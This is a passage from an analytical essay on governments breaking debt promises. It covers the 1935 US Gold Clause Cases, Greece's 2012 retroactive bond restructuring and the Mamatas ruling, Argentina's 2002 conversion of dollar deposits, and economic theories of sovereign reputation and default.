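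Chief Justice Hughes, writing for the majority, accepted almost all of Perry's argument but did not award him the money he claimed. He read the clause as an assurance that the lender would not lose through depreciation. Congress could regulate the currency, he reasoned, but it could not use that power to cancel debts it had contracted under its power to borrow "on the credit of the United States". Otherwise the Constitution would have authorised "a vain promise". If Congress could change the kind of money it owed, it could also change the amount. He also relied on the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids anyone to question the validity of the public debt.

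Three other justices joined this reasoning, and the four dissenters also thought Congress had exceeded its power. Perry lost even though eight of the nine justices agreed that the government had no right to break its promise to him.

Perry lost on damages. Hughes said that a claimant can recover only his actual loss from a breach, and that the Court of Claims, where Perry had sued, could not hear a case for merely nominal damages. He reasoned that 10,000 old gold dollars would have been worth no more to Perry in 1934 than 10,000 paper ones. Without a licence, Perry could not lawfully have exported them or traded them for foreign currency, and there was no free market for gold at home. He could only have used them as money, and Congress had made all forms of money equal in value. Perry had not tried to show that he had lost buying power, and Hughes thought paying him more than $10,000 would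 be "an unjustified enrichment".

The comparison with gold coin is the weak part of this argument. Hughes himself read the clause as protecting lenders against depreciation, and the government could have honoured it in paper without giving Perry any gold. The point about purchasing power is better, because prices had fallen steeply in the Depression and a paper dollar still bought a good deal, but the bond defined its value in gold rather than in purchasing power.

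### Stone and McReynolds

Justice Stone cast the fifth vote against Perry but thought Hughes's two conclusions contradicted each other. Perry was free to hold and spend paper dollars. Only the joint resolution's rule that debtors pay dollar for dollar kept him from collecting 16,931 of them. Stone reasoned that if Perry could not recover, the rule must be valid, and Congress's power over money must prevail over its promises to bondholders.

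Stone called the government's action a repudiation and said he deplored it. But he saw no benefit to Perry in hearing that he had "an inviolable right" when the Court was denying him any remedy. He also worried that the majority's language could obstruct a later Congress that wanted to return to gold at a lower value. In any case, the government could block such suits by withdrawing its consent to be sued.

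Justice McReynolds, writing for the four dissenters, started from the same inconsistency but reached the opposite result. The U.S. Supreme Court had long read a gold clause as a promise of gold or its value in currency, and Congress had banned people only from holding the gold. That value was easy to calculate because the government was buying gold at the new price. In June 1934, Congress had made the calculation for another creditor, appropriating $23,862,750.78 to compensate the Philippine government for its losses from the devaluation.

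McReynolds compared the government to a private debtor who hides his assets and then says he cannot pay, which any court would treat as fraud. He wrote that the majority's rule made default "both easy and safe", and he saw no limit to what it allowed. If Congress could cut the dollar to 15 grains of gold and keep the profit, estimated at $2.8 billion, it could cut the dollar to one grain and perhaps wipe out the national debt.

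McReynolds seems to me to have the better argument on Perry's damages, and Hughes had no real answer to the Philippine payment. McReynolds is less convincing on private debts, because he dismissed forecasts of financial disaster as exaggerated and said little about how railways and other companies would have paid 69 percent more.

### Roosevelt's plan for losing

The justices had questioned the government's lawyer so hard that officials prepared for defeat. According to The Jackson List's *White House Discussion of the Possibility of Losing in the Supreme Court* (2025), Roosevelt discussed the cases with Treasury officials on the evening of 10 January 1935, while the Court was still hearing them. Those present included Robert Jackson, who later joined the Court and dissented in favour of the Idaho wheat farmers.

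Roosevelt had an address ready, and Rauchway's *Compelled to look beyond* quotes its conclusion, in which he would have said that the danger to the country compelled him to look past the letter of the law to its spirit. Constituting America's *Gold Clause Cases (1935)* adds that the attorney general privately advised him to appoint extra justices at once and demand a rehearing.

It is debatable how lawless the plan was. Baude (2015), in *Jurisdiction and Constitutional Crisis*, argues that its core was legal, at least for government bonds. A judgment for Perry would have decided only his own claim. Other bondholders would have had to sue separately, and the government planned to plead sovereign immunity in those suits. Baude finds it harder to defend the 90-day moratorium on bond payments that Roosevelt apparently intended to impose first. He also points out that immunity would not have helped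 with the railway bonds, because the government was not the debtor.

If Baude is right, a victory for Perry might have done very little for anyone else, because a president could have obeyed the judgment by paying Perry an extra $6,931.25 and legally refused to pay everyone else.

### Closing the courts

The government closed the courts to bondholders even though it had won. Perry had failed because he had not proved a loss, so a bondholder with better evidence might still win. In June, Roosevelt (1935) asked Congress in *Message to Congress on Gold Clauses in Government Bonds* to end the uncertainty by withdrawing the government's consent to suits on its currency and securities. The Supreme Court had confirmed in *Lynch* the year before that Congress could do this.

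Congress passed the resolution on 27 August 1935. It allowed suits that began by 1 January 1936. After that, bondholders could claim no more than the face value of a bond. A bondholder who thought he could prove a loss, which Perry had failed to do, had about four months to sue.

Some bondholders tried a claim that fitted within the new limits. One of them, Smyth, owned a $10,000 Liberty bond that paid 3.5 percent and was due in 1947. The Treasury had called it for early repayment in June 1935, and under the bond's terms interest stopped on the redemption date. Smyth argued that the call was void because the government could not redeem a gold bond with paper, so interest was still running. He sued for the next half-yearly coupon, $175 in ordinary dollars. If he was right, he could keep collecting interest until 1947 or until the government properly redeemed the bond.

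In *Smyth v. United States* (1937), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the bondholder. Justice Cardozo wrote that a notice of redemption only moved the due date forward. It did not promise any particular kind of money, and the government owed whatever the Constitution and the statutes required on the new date. If the government paid too little, the holder could sue for the principal but could not collect more interest. Cardozo said this made it unnecessary to decide any constitutional question.

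Stone thought the Court had to answer the question. He read the bond as requiring the government to pay the gold value if it redeemed early. The government had never been ready to do that, so Smyth should win unless the joint resolution was valid. Stone would have held that it was. Since the government could always escape its obligations on the bonds by refusing to be sued, he did not see how the power to borrow could restrict its power over money. McReynolds, now joined by two other dissenters, replied that an option to redeem at face value meant face value in gold dollars, so a notice offering paper worth 59 percent of that did not redeem the bonds.

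Cardozo's reading of the contract is reasonable, but the remedy he described was mostly unavailable because by 1937 a holder could no longer start a suit for more than the face value of his principal. The government had kept its right under the bond to repay early without honoring the gold clause that went with it.

### Default or necessity?

Edwards and colleagues call the episode a default that cost investors 41 percent, and note that Reinhart and Rogoff include it in their standard list of sovereign defaults. It meets the usual definition of default. Long (2025) likewise reads *Perry* as a ruling that the repudiation was unconstitutional but that the claimant had no redress.

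The defence is that keeping the promise would have been ruinous. Law professor Gerard Magliocca treats the cases as a study of what officials do when the rule of law and necessity conflict. In an abstract reproduced in Legal History Blog's *Magliocca on the Gold Clause Cases* (2010), he explains that deflation was forcing debtors to repay much more than they had originally owed, and that Congress acted to stop a wave of bankruptcies.

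The reaction of financial markets supports this defence for private debts. Chicago Booth's *Is It Better to Forgive than Receive?* describes the economist Randall Kroszner's study of prices around the day of the ruling. Shares in companies with debt returned 5 percent that day, compared with 3.5 percent for shares in companies without debt. Corporate bonds rose by an average of 0.89 percent, even though the Court had just ruled that their owners would get $1 instead of $1.69. Bonds of weaker companies rose more.

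Suppose a company is worth $130 million and owes $100 million. With the gold clause, it owes $169 million and goes bankrupt. If lawyers, delay and disruption use up $35 million, its creditors share $95 million. Without the clause, they get the full $100 million. Kroszner also argues that heavily indebted owners avoid good investments, because the profits would go to creditors, and may gamble on bad ones. Gomes and colleagues, writing for VoxEU, found that companies with gold-clause debt cut their investment in 1933 and 1934, and that the ruling sharply reversed those cuts.

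One day's prices are limited evidence because they also reflect relief that the uncertainty was over, and companies without debt gained too. But the gains on weak companies' bonds would be hard to explain if investors thought creditors had simply lost.

The prices of government bonds with gold clauses fell on the same day. Investors hardly doubted that the Treasury could pay the larger sum, so cancelling the clause cost its creditors money without saving them from a bankruptcy. The case for necessity is therefore much weaker for Perry's bond than for a railway's, and would have to rest on the considerable burden to taxpayers. An extra 69 percent on $21 billion of gold bonds is about $14.5 billion, or more than a fifth of national income, though the Treasury would have paid it over many years as the bonds fell due.

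### What the breach cost the Treasury

McReynolds predicted moral and financial chaos. Vladeck observes in *178. The Gold Clause Cases* that people saw the rulings in apocalyptic terms at the time but no longer do. Edwards and colleagues examined the Treasury's later borrowing and found little damage.

They first compared Treasury auctions from 1930 to 1936. Investors applied for 5.23 times as much debt as the Treasury offered before the joint resolution, and 5.93 times as much afterwards. But the Treasury had also changed the mix of securities it sold. After adjusting for this and other differences, they found that the ratio fell by 1.85, which is not statistically significant. With only 62 auctions, the margin of error is wide enough to include a fall of more than six. The Treasury had no trouble selling its debt, but the test could easily have missed a substantial fall in demand.

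Holders of maturing gold bonds could exchange them for new bonds without the clause, and they exchanged more than 80 percent of the bonds by value. Edwards and colleagues estimate that losing the gold clause reduced this share by about seven percentage points. Bondholders had some reason besides loyalty to accept, since an exchange let them buy the new bonds at face value when the market price might be higher.

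Finally, they compared yields on similar government bonds with and without gold clauses. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point.

| Period | Extra yield on bonds without a gold clause |
|---|---|
| August 1933 to the devaluation in January 1934 | about 0 basis points |
| Rest of 1934 | 4.8 |
| January 1935 to the ruling | 8.8 |
| After the ruling, to May 1935 | 8.4 |

Investors still paid a little more for a clause that no court would enforce, perhaps because they hoped that the country would return to gold or that the Court would change its mind. About $12 billion of gold bonds remained by the time of the ruling, and honouring the clause on them would have cost the Treasury an extra $8.3 billion. By comparison, an additional 8.4 basis points of interest on the whole public debt of $28.5 billion comes to only about $24 million a year.

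That comparison probably understates the cost. The Treasury issued both groups of bonds, so if investors had come to distrust it in general, yields on both would have risen and the gap between them would not show it. Edwards and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know what rates the Treasury would have paid if it had kept its promise.

The prices of foreign governments' dollar bonds show some sign of distrust. Before June 1933, British, French and Swiss bonds in New York yielded between 0.7 and 1.5 percentage points more than comparable Treasury bonds. Over the next eight months they yielded about two points less. Edwards and colleagues interpret this as a flight to safer borrowers. But Treasury yields barely moved, and some of the foreign yields fell below zero, which is hard to explain by safety alone. Buyers may have expected payment in gold or a stronger currency, although Edwards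 and colleagues think this unlikely.

Edwards and colleagues suggest that investors may have regarded the breach as an excusable default, one that lenders forgive because the debtor was in exceptional trouble. Congress had treated all creditors alike, and most holders of Treasury debt were Americans living through the same Depression. Many foreign governments had defaulted between 1930 and 1932, so investors had fewer safe places to move their money. Edwards and colleagues also suggest that many bondholders may never have understood that they had lost anything, since they received every dollar printed on the bond. If so, the episode is a poor guide to how investors would have reacted to an open refusal to pay.

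## Rewriting contracts by statute: Greece in 2012 and Argentina in 2001–2002

In 2012 the Greek parliament added a term to bonds that investors already held, whereas the US Congress had removed one in 1933. Because Greece had adopted the euro, it could not devalue its currency as Roosevelt had. But Greek law governed most of its bonds, and parliament could change that law.

*The Greek Debt Restructuring* (Zettelmeyer, Trebesch and Gulati, 2013) puts these bonds at €177.3 billion, just over 86 percent of the debt that Greece asked private creditors to exchange. Foreign law, usually English, governed most of the rest.

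The crisis had begun in October 2009, when a new government revealed that Greece had understated its deficits for years. By the spring of 2010 investors would no longer lend to Greece at interest rates it could afford, and European governments and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) agreed to lend it €110 billion. This was not enough, and in October 2011 euro-area leaders called on private creditors to give up half the face value of their Greek bonds.

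### Why creditors would refuse

Under the original contracts, Greece could not change what it owed on a domestic-law bond without the consent of every holder of that bond. A creditor who refused would keep a claim to full payment, and Greece would be better able to pay it because the other creditors had accepted less. Holders of bonds that were due soon had the best reason to refuse. One bond of €14.4 billion fell due on 20 March 2012, and Greece was unlikely to default again in the few days between a successful exchange and that date.

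Most of Greece's English-law bonds had a collective action clause to deal with this problem, which let a set majority of bondholders change a bond's terms for all of them. The Greek-law bonds had no such clause. Parliament could have legislated lower payments directly, but Zettelmeyer and colleagues point out that this might have looked like expropriation, and that creditors could have challenged it under the Greek constitution, the European Convention on Human Rights and international law. Parliament instead added a collective action clause to the existing Greek-law bonds and let the creditors vote.

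### Law 4050

The Greek Government Gazette's *ΝΟΜΟΣ ΥΠ’ ΑΡΙΘ. 4050* (2012), dated 23 February, contains the rules. The cabinet chose which bonds to include and what to offer for them. Bondholders had at least ten days to decide. Holders of half the total principal had to take part, and holders of two-thirds of the participating principal had to vote in favour. Once the cabinet approved the result, the decision bound every holder and overrode any conflicting law or contract.

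The two-thirds requirement applied only to those who voted, so in principle holders of one-third of the debt, about €59 billion, could bind the holders of all €177 billion. Greece could not vote its own holdings.

Parliament also pooled the votes of all the bonds, which made changes much harder to block than under the English-law version of the clause. English-law holders voted separately on each bond, usually with a threshold between two-thirds and 75 percent. With a 75 percent threshold and full turnout, a fund could block changes to a bond with €1 billion outstanding by buying a little over €250 million of it. Blocking the pooled Greek vote would have taken more than €53 billion of bonds at the turnout Greece got.

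The Greek Ministry of Finance (2012) published the result on 9 March.

| Holders of Greek-law bonds | Principal (€ billion) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Offered their bonds for exchange | 146.2 | 82.5% |
| Agreed to the change without offering their bonds | 5.9 | 3.3% |
| Voted against | 9.3 | 5.3% |
| Did not respond | 15.9 | 9.0% |

The Bank of Greece's *Act of the Governor* (2012) certified that holders of 94 percent of the principal voted were in favour. The clause then bound holders of about €25 billion who had voted against the change or ignored it. Greece wanted to exchange €205.5 billion in total, including foreign-law bonds and the debts of state companies, and creditors had accepted for about €172 billion of this, or 84 percent. Using the clause raised the share to 95.7 percent, according to a second release from the Greek Ministry of Finance (2012). After late acceptances by holders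 of foreign-law bonds, the final figure was 96.9 percent.

The Greek government called the exchange voluntary. On the day of the result, the industry committee that rules on credit default swaps, a kind of insurance against default, decided that Greece had triggered the swaps by forcing unwilling creditors to take part.

Even some of the votes in favour were not very free, because large banks and insurers held much of the debt and their governments and regulators wanted them to accept. The chief executive of Commerzbank said their participation was "as voluntary as a confession during the Spanish inquisition". Zettelmeyer and colleagues cite market estimates that institutions open to official pressure held at most €120 billion. Approval required two-thirds of the principal that voted, or about €108 billion, so these institutions may have come close to approving the change alone. But many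 other creditors also accepted, and the majority would have been far smaller if most holders had been determined to refuse.

The cabinet could also choose which bonds to include, which let it spare Greece's most powerful creditors. The European Central Bank, the largest bondholder, held €42.7 billion of Greek bonds. Shortly before the offer, Greece exchanged these for new bonds with the same payments and dates and left them out of the vote. It did the same with €13.5 billion held by national central banks. Pooling therefore treated private creditors equally with one another, but not with these central banks, which took no losses.

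### What the creditors lost

For each €100 of old bonds, creditors received €15 in short-term notes of the European Financial Stability Facility, the euro area's rescue fund, and €31.50 in new Greek bonds due between 2023 and 2042. They also received a security that would pay a little extra if Greece's economy grew faster than forecast. The market valued this security at about 23 cents. The face value of the creditors' claim fell by 53.5 percent.

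The economic loss, or haircut, was larger because the new bonds paid low interest over a long period. They traded at an average yield of 15.3 percent, so the whole package was worth about €23 for every €100 of the old bonds' face value. Newspapers compared these two figures and reported a loss of more than 75 percent.

Zettelmeyer and colleagues consider that comparison misleading because most of the old bonds were not yet due. A creditor who kept an old bond would still have been waiting for payment from the same risky debtor. At the same 15.3 percent yield, the old bonds were worth an average of €65.30 per €100, so the haircut is 1 − 23.1/65.3, or about 65 percent. A second method gives a haircut of just under 60 percent. It assumes that Greece was especially likely to default again in the next few years, which lowers the value of the old bonds.

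Creditors received the same package regardless of when their old bonds were due, so their losses differed greatly. Those due to be repaid within a year lost 75 percent or more, while those with bonds maturing after 2025 lost less than half. Zettelmeyer and colleagues suspect that the negotiators had little sympathy for the holders of short-dated bonds, many of whom had bought them cheaply in the hope of full repayment.

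Greece gained about €100 billion in present value, roughly half its annual output, after deducting the cost of rescuing its banks from their losses. It had to borrow the short-term notes that made up almost two-thirds of the package's value. Venizelos (2020), who was finance minister at the time, stresses in *The Influence of the 2012 Restructuring* how exceptional this funding was.

### The bonds parliament could not reach

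On 5 March 2012, three days before the deadline, Venizelos warned that anyone who expected to hold out and be paid in full was mistaken. In April the Greek Ministry of Finance (2012) still said it would ask holdouts to accept equivalent debt relief.

Holders of €6.4 billion refused anyway. Their holdings were spread over 25 bonds, 24 of them under foreign law. Bondholders had voted the change down in 16 cases. The first of the bonds fell due on 15 May 2012, with €435 million outstanding, and Greece paid it in full. According to Zettelmeyer and colleagues, a fund that had earlier held out against Brazil and Argentina reportedly owned almost all of it. By July 2013 Greece had paid the holdouts in full on all seven bonds that had matured.

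Greek legislation could not change these contracts, and the holders could have sued abroad. The sum was also small. Cutting the €6.4 billion face value by 53.5 percent would have saved €3.4 billion, while the exchange had already reduced the debt by €107 billion. If foreign law had governed all €205 billion, Greece could not have paid everyone who refused, so the holdouts' success depended on most creditors having weaker contracts. Some foreign-law bonds were not safe either, because they had clauses through which a majority of holders bound the rest. Holders of about 71 percent of the foreign-law debt eventually took part in the exchange.

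English law governed the new bonds. A further agreement required bondholders and the European rescue fund to share any shortfall in Greece's payments in proportion to what each was owed. Greece had to offer creditors more protection because it had just rewritten, by statute, bonds that lacked it. When Greece wanted further debt relief in December 2012, it bought bonds back from willing sellers. Zettelmeyer and colleagues found that this buyback saved relatively little, partly because it was voluntary.

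### Mamatas v. Greece

After Greece's highest administrative court rejected their claim, some 6,320 Greek citizens who had refused the exchange took their case to the European Court of Human Rights. Their holdings ranged from €10,000 to €1.51 million. Individuals owned only about 1 percent of the public debt and had no part in the negotiations. The authorities had said that the cuts would not affect them, but in December 2011 the IMF asked Greece to include them.

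The European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously against the individual bondholders in July 2016, for reasons summarised in its *The “haircut” on bonds held by individuals* (2016). The forced exchange interfered with the bondholders' property, but a state may do this by law, in the public interest, if it doesn't place an excessive burden on the owner. The court allows governments wide discretion in economic policy, and it found that saving Greece from bankruptcy was clearly in the public interest. The judges thought the plan would almost certainly have collapsed if it had needed everyone's agreement or had applied only to those who consented.

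The court also declined to measure the loss against the bonds' face value, because by February 2012 they were worth much less and Greece would probably have been unable to pay them in full when they fell due. The applicants could have sold their bonds before the deadline. The court added that investors should have known that lending to a heavily indebted state was risky.

The applicants also complained that the state had treated small savers like banks, though some of these savers had invested more than €100,000. The court replied that exempting some holders would have caused a rush to move bonds into the exempt group, and that it would have been hard to decide quickly and fairly whom to exempt.

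In its summary of *Mamatas and Others v. Greece* (2016), the European Court of Human Rights acknowledges that neither the old bonds nor Greek law provided for a collective action clause when Greece issued the bonds. The judges gave this little weight because such clauses were common elsewhere. Their use of market value to measure bondholders' losses is more troubling, because a bond's price falls when investors expect the state to break its promise. The more widely people expect a breach, the less each bondholder loses by this measure. The right to sell before the deadline doesn't protect bondholders much either, because buyers would already have lowered their offers to account for the exchange.

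The ruling is easier to defend because Greece could not pay everyone. Any alternative would have left the average creditor with a loss, and any individual who escaped it would have done so at the expense of others. That defence would not cover a state that could pay but chose not to. A 2017 post on Oxford Law Blogs argued that other euro-area governments could still lawfully change their domestic-law bonds as Greece did, but only under certain conditions, including one about the bonds' market value.

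### A peso for a dollar

Argentina's parliament made much stronger promises than Greece's before breaking them. In 1989 prices rose by more than 3,000 percent. In January 1990 the government converted most time deposits into ten-year dollar bonds, and the Supreme Court later upheld this as an emergency measure.

Congress tried to restore trust with the Convertibility Law of 1991. The law required the central bank to sell dollars to anyone at a fixed rate, which became one peso to the dollar when Argentina introduced a new currency in 1992. The bank also had to hold reserves at least equal to the money it had issued. Only Congress could change the rate, so a president could not devalue by order. Inflation almost disappeared within a few years.

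The law also required debtors to repay foreign-currency debts in the same currency. Savers opened dollar accounts and banks made dollar loans, often to people who earned pesos. By 2001 roughly 70 percent of deposits were in dollars. But the required reserves covered only the currency the central bank had issued, not the deposits, which were several times larger than the reserves.

Argentina fell into recession in 1998. Brazil, its main trading partner, let its currency fall in January 1999, while the peso stayed tied to a strong dollar. A devaluation would have helped exporters but ruined many people with dollar debts. During 2001 depositors began to doubt that the peg would survive, and deposits fell by about a fifth.

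### Untouchable deposits

At the end of August 2001 Argentina's Congress passed Law 25.466, which declared bank deposits "intangible", or untouchable. The law barred the state from exchanging deposits for government bonds, postponing their repayment, or changing their interest rate or currency. These prohibitions covered what the government had done in 1990. Congress also declared that depositors' rights under the law were acquired rights, which the constitution protected as property.

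The banks owed the depositors their money, and the state had promised only to leave those contracts alone. It is hard to tell whether anyone believed that promise. Withdrawals slowed in September, but the IMF had just enlarged its loan to Argentina by $8 billion, which would have reassured depositors even without the promise. By November they were withdrawing heavily again.

On 1 December the government limited cash withdrawals to 250 pesos or dollars a week. Depositors could still pay by card or cheque and move money between Argentine banks, but they could not take their savings out of the system. Argentines called this the *corralito*, or little pen. Protests followed, and President Fernando de la Rúa resigned on 20 December. Within days a short-lived successor stopped payment on most of the government's bonds, and this default later led to NML Capital's lawsuits.

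Congress chose Eduardo Duhalde as president on 1 January 2002, and he promised that anyone who had deposited dollars would receive dollars. Five days later, Congress ended the peg and, for the duration of the emergency, suspended Law 25.466, which had been in force for little more than three months. If Congress had repealed only the Convertibility Law, depositors would have kept their claims to dollars, but the banks couldn't have paid them because borrowers who earned pesos couldn't have repaid dollar loans after a devaluation.

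### What $10,000 became

On 3 February 2002 Duhalde issued Decree 214, which converted dollar bank deposits into pesos at 1.40 to the dollar and dollar bank loans at 1.00. A bank with $100 of deposits and $100 of loans now owed its depositors 140 pesos but was owed only 100 by its borrowers. The government covered much of the gap by giving banks its own bonds, so taxpayers bore part of the cost. In January Congress had limited the one-to-one rate to debts of up to $100,000, but the decree removed this limit, so large companies that earned dollars from exports also benefited.

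A deposit of $10,000 became 14,000 pesos. The government let the peso float a week later, and by the end of June a dollar cost about 3.80 pesos, so the deposit was worth about $3,700. By the end of the year the peso had recovered to about 3.37 to the dollar, and the deposit was worth about $4,150.

The decree also gave depositors some protection against inflation by linking their balances to an index based on consumer prices, which rose by about 40.5 percent by the end of 2002. By then the 14,000 pesos had become about 19,700, worth some $5,800, so the depositor had lost about 42 percent in dollars, before a small amount of interest. The authorities had also postponed repayment of most larger time deposits. Someone who owed a bank $10,000, by contrast, now owed 10,000 pesos before indexing, or less than $3,000 at the year-end rate.

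The loss looks smaller when measured by what the money could buy in Argentina. Prices there rose much less than the dollar, so a depositor who spent only pesos kept most of the original deposit's purchasing power. But many people had chosen dollars because they did not trust the government to manage the peso, and the state had promised not to change the currency of their accounts.

### From Smith to Massa

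Depositors sued in large numbers, using the *amparo*, a fast procedure for protecting constitutional rights. At the end of December 2001 the Supreme Court sided with a bank against one depositor. On 1 February 2002 it changed course, holding in *Smith* that the limits on withdrawals interfered unreasonably with property and relying partly on the deposit law. The justices had political reasons to please depositors, since protesters were demanding their removal and members of Congress wanted to impeach them.

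The decree that converted deposits came two days later and also suspended depositors' lawsuits for 180 days. In April Argentina's Congress restricted court orders that let depositors collect before a final ruling, with exceptions for reasons such as age and ill health. The US Congress had similarly closed the courts to gold bondholders, but Argentina was less successful. Its judges kept ordering banks to pay, and tens of thousands of depositors recovered dollars or enough pesos to buy them.

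On 5 March 2003 the Supreme Court ruled on the conversion of dollar deposits into pesos, in a case over about $247 million that the province of San Luis had at a state-owned bank. The Court held, by five votes to three, that the state may delay payment in an emergency but may not destroy the substance of a property right. It ordered the bank to return the dollars or their market value in pesos, and gave the two sides 60 days to agree on how.

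Néstor Kirchner became president that May and soon urged Congress to remove justices whom many Argentines regarded as loyal to former president Carlos Menem. By October 2004, three of the five justices in the San Luis majority had resigned and the Senate had removed a fourth.

That month the Court upheld the conversion in *Bustos*, by five votes to one. The three dissenters from *San Luis* joined two of Kirchner's appointees in the majority. Carlos Fayt, the only member of the old majority still on the Court, dissented.

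Kirchner may not have replaced the justices to save the conversion. The Senate removed Eduardo Moliné O'Connor on charges concerning another case, and Kirchner had opened his nominations to public comment, which made the new appointments more respectable than many earlier ones. But a depositor who relied on the *San Luis* ruling lost its protection after nineteen months, though the constitution had not changed.

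The *Bustos* majority reasoned partly that depositors had not shown that their indexed pesos bought less in Argentina than their dollars had. Chief Justice Hughes had used much the same argument against John Perry in 1935. The argument is stronger in *Bustos* because the peso deposits rose with prices, unlike Perry's payment. But it still doesn't justify making someone who was promised dollars accept equivalent purchasing power in Argentina instead.

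Many lower courts refused to follow *Bustos*, and the Supreme Court settled the matter with a compromise in *Massa* on 27 December 2006. The depositor would receive 1.40 pesos for each dollar, adjusted for inflation up to the day of payment, plus simple interest of 4 percent a year, minus anything the bank had already paid. The Court kept the government's conversion rate, but by then the total was close to the market value of the original dollars.

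The price index had risen by about 90 percent since February 2002, so a deposit of $10,000 came to about 26,500 pesos, or about 31,700 with nearly five years' interest. At roughly 3.07 pesos to the dollar, that was worth about $10,300. American prices had risen by about 13 percent over the same period, so the depositor was still somewhat worse off and had gone almost five years without the money. The same formula would have given only about $6,000 at the end of 2002. Depositors did better by 2006 because Argentine prices had kept rising while the price of a dollar in pesos had not, which no judge could have known in advance.

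Depositors who had given up earlier did not benefit from this. In *Cabrera*, in July 2004, the Court rejected a depositor's claim for the difference after he had withdrawn his money at 1.40 without protest. People who had needed their savings in 2002, or could not afford a lawyer, often had to accept the government's terms.

### How much the safeguards protected

The Greek holdouts whose bonds were under foreign law did better than anyone else in either case. They were paid in full and on time, and most did not have to sue, because the Greek parliament could not change their contracts and Greece found it cheaper to pay a small group than to fight it. The Greek citizens who relied on human rights law got a hearing four years later but received no money.

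Argentina's constitution gave its depositors more protection, but they were unusually well placed to use it. They were numerous and could sue individually in local courts that issued orders quickly. Those who collected in 2002 ended up much better off than those who waited for the Supreme Court. The protection also depended on the judges, who relied on the property clause to justify a full refund in 2003 but did not apply it to prevent the conversion in 2004.

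The law on untouchable deposits protected depositors least when they needed it, because a single article of a later statute suspended it. It still gave judges a specific promise to cite alongside the general right to property, which probably helped depositors win in *Smith* and *San Luis*. But the courts might well have ruled the same way without it, since the constitution already protected property.

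The Convertibility Law did much more to make breaking a promise harmful, but this did not protect depositors. People believed the law, so they signed a great many contracts in dollars, and governments kept the peg through three years of recession partly because ending it would bankrupt so many borrowers. Output fell by about 11 percent in 2002, although the recession and the bank run had started earlier and would have done damage in any case. But the dollar contracts that made devaluation so harmful also made it much more expensive to honour deposits afterwards. If the peso had floated and there had been only a few dollar accounts, Argentina could probably have left those accounts alone.

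## Reputation and the record of sovereign default

After Argentina defaulted in 2001, its creditors spent years learning that they could seize little of its property. Yet governments usually repay lenders who have almost as little power to force repayment. The standard explanation is that governments will want to borrow again.

### The threat of no more credit

Jonathan Eaton and Mark Gersovitz set out the best-known version of this theory in 1981. In their model, a country's income rises and falls, so it borrows in bad years and repays in good ones. Lenders have no court or army to enforce repayment, so they can only refuse to lend to a defaulter ever again, which would leave it to live on whatever it earns each year.

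In this theory, G, the yearly gain from being trusted, might come from using credit to keep consumption steady. Suppose income is 120 in good years and 80 in bad ones, and satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption, a common way to assume that each extra dollar matters less than the last. People would be as happy with a steady 98 as with these swings, so credit that gives them a steady 100 is worth about 2 a year. At a discount factor of 0.95, losing that credit forever costs 19 × 2 = 38. The country therefore repays debts of up to about 38, and lenders who understand this won't lend it more.

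If income swings between 140 and 60 instead, steady credit is worth about 8.3 a year and the borrowing limit rises to almost 160. In this model, a country with an unstable income can borrow more because losing access to credit would hurt it more. Real lenders also have to worry that such a country will be unable to pay.

### Saving instead of borrowing

Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff objected in 1989 that a defaulter can still save. Suppose a country's debt alternates between 100 and 60, at 5 percent interest. In a good year it pays 5 in interest and 40 of the principal. In the next bad year it owes 3 in interest and borrows 40, so it receives 37 net. The country could instead default when it owes 100 and put the 40 it would have repaid in a foreign bank.

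| | Good year | Bad year |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its promise | Pays 45 | Receives 37 |
| Defaults and saves | Deposits 40 | Withdraws 42 |

The defaulter is 5 better off every year, the interest on the 100 it never repaid. Its income is just as steady as before, and nobody has to trust it. Lenders who foresee this won't let the debt reach 100. But the same reasoning applies to any lower peak in the debt, so they lend nothing.

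Actual incomes don't alternate so neatly, and savings might run out after several bad years. Bulow and Rogoff therefore assume that the defaulter can also buy insurance abroad by paying in advance. Thies summarises their conclusion in *Repudiation in antebellum Mississippi*: under very general conditions, reputation alone is not enough, so lenders may need some other sanction.

Creditors might try to seize the savings, but NML Capital's failure to take Argentina's central bank reserves suggests that a careful government could protect them. A better reply, which Manuel Amador developed, is that politicians may not be able to save. A minister who leaves 40 in a foreign bank gives her successor 42 to spend, so she spends the 40 herself, and the country still needs to borrow in the next bad year. But an impatient minister also cares less about losing future credit, which weakens this reply.

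Harold Cole and Patrick Kehoe argued that a government that defaults could lose trust outside the bond market. A company deciding whether to build a factory may conclude that a government that cheats its bondholders would also seize factories, and decide against building. Savings don't replace that lost investment. The argument holds only if the company sees the promise to repay bondholders and the promise not to seize factories as similar.

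### Learning what kind of borrower a state is

Michael Tomz's *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007) treats reputation as something lenders learn. It divides governments into three types: stalwarts, which pay in good times and bad; fair-weather borrowers, which pay only in good times; and lemons, which may default even then. Lenders can't observe a government's type, so they infer it from what the government does and how hard it would have been to pay.

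Suppose 30 percent of new borrowers are stalwarts, 60 percent are fair-weather borrowers and 10 percent are lemons that never pay. One year in ten is bad, and a lender loses everything in a default. The table shows what lenders should conclude after watching a new borrower for one year, and the interest rate at which they would break even.

| What lenders have seen | Chance of payment next year | Break-even interest rate |
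|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 84% | 19% |
| Payment in a good year | 93% | 7% |
| Payment in a bad year | 100% | 0% |
| Default in a bad year | 77% | 30% |
| Default in a good year | 0% | None |

Paying in a bad year earns a borrower far more trust than paying in a good one, because only the most reliable borrowers do it. After a default in a bad year, lenders charge the borrower more but still lend to it. This fits the suggestion that investors excused the United States for breaching the gold clause because it did so during the Depression.

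Tomz found that new borrowers paid higher rates than established ones, and that the difference shrank as they kept repaying. He concluded from three centuries of lending that reputation explains repayment better than sanctions do. His theory explains why lenders return to some defaulters and not others. It doesn't fully answer Bulow and Rogoff, since a government that can save and insure itself has little reason to care what lenders have learned about it.

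### Two centuries of bonds

Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, in *This Time Is Different* (2009), counted at least 250 defaults on external debt since 1800, on average more than one a year worldwide. According to the NBER's *Explaining Why Investors Hold Sovereign Bonds with Default Risk*, Greece has defaulted on its external bonds seven times since 1826, Venezuela nine times, and Mexico ten times, or about once every two decades.

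Investors have nevertheless done well. In *Sovereign Bonds Since Waterloo*, Meyer, Reinhart and Trebesch (2022) collected some 266,000 monthly prices of foreign-currency government bonds traded in London and New York from 1815 to 2016. Investors earned an average of more than 6 percent a year after inflation, including periods of default, war and crisis, which was 3 to 4 percentage points more than they earned on US or British government bonds. They also found that complete repudiation was rare and that the median haircut was below 50 percent.

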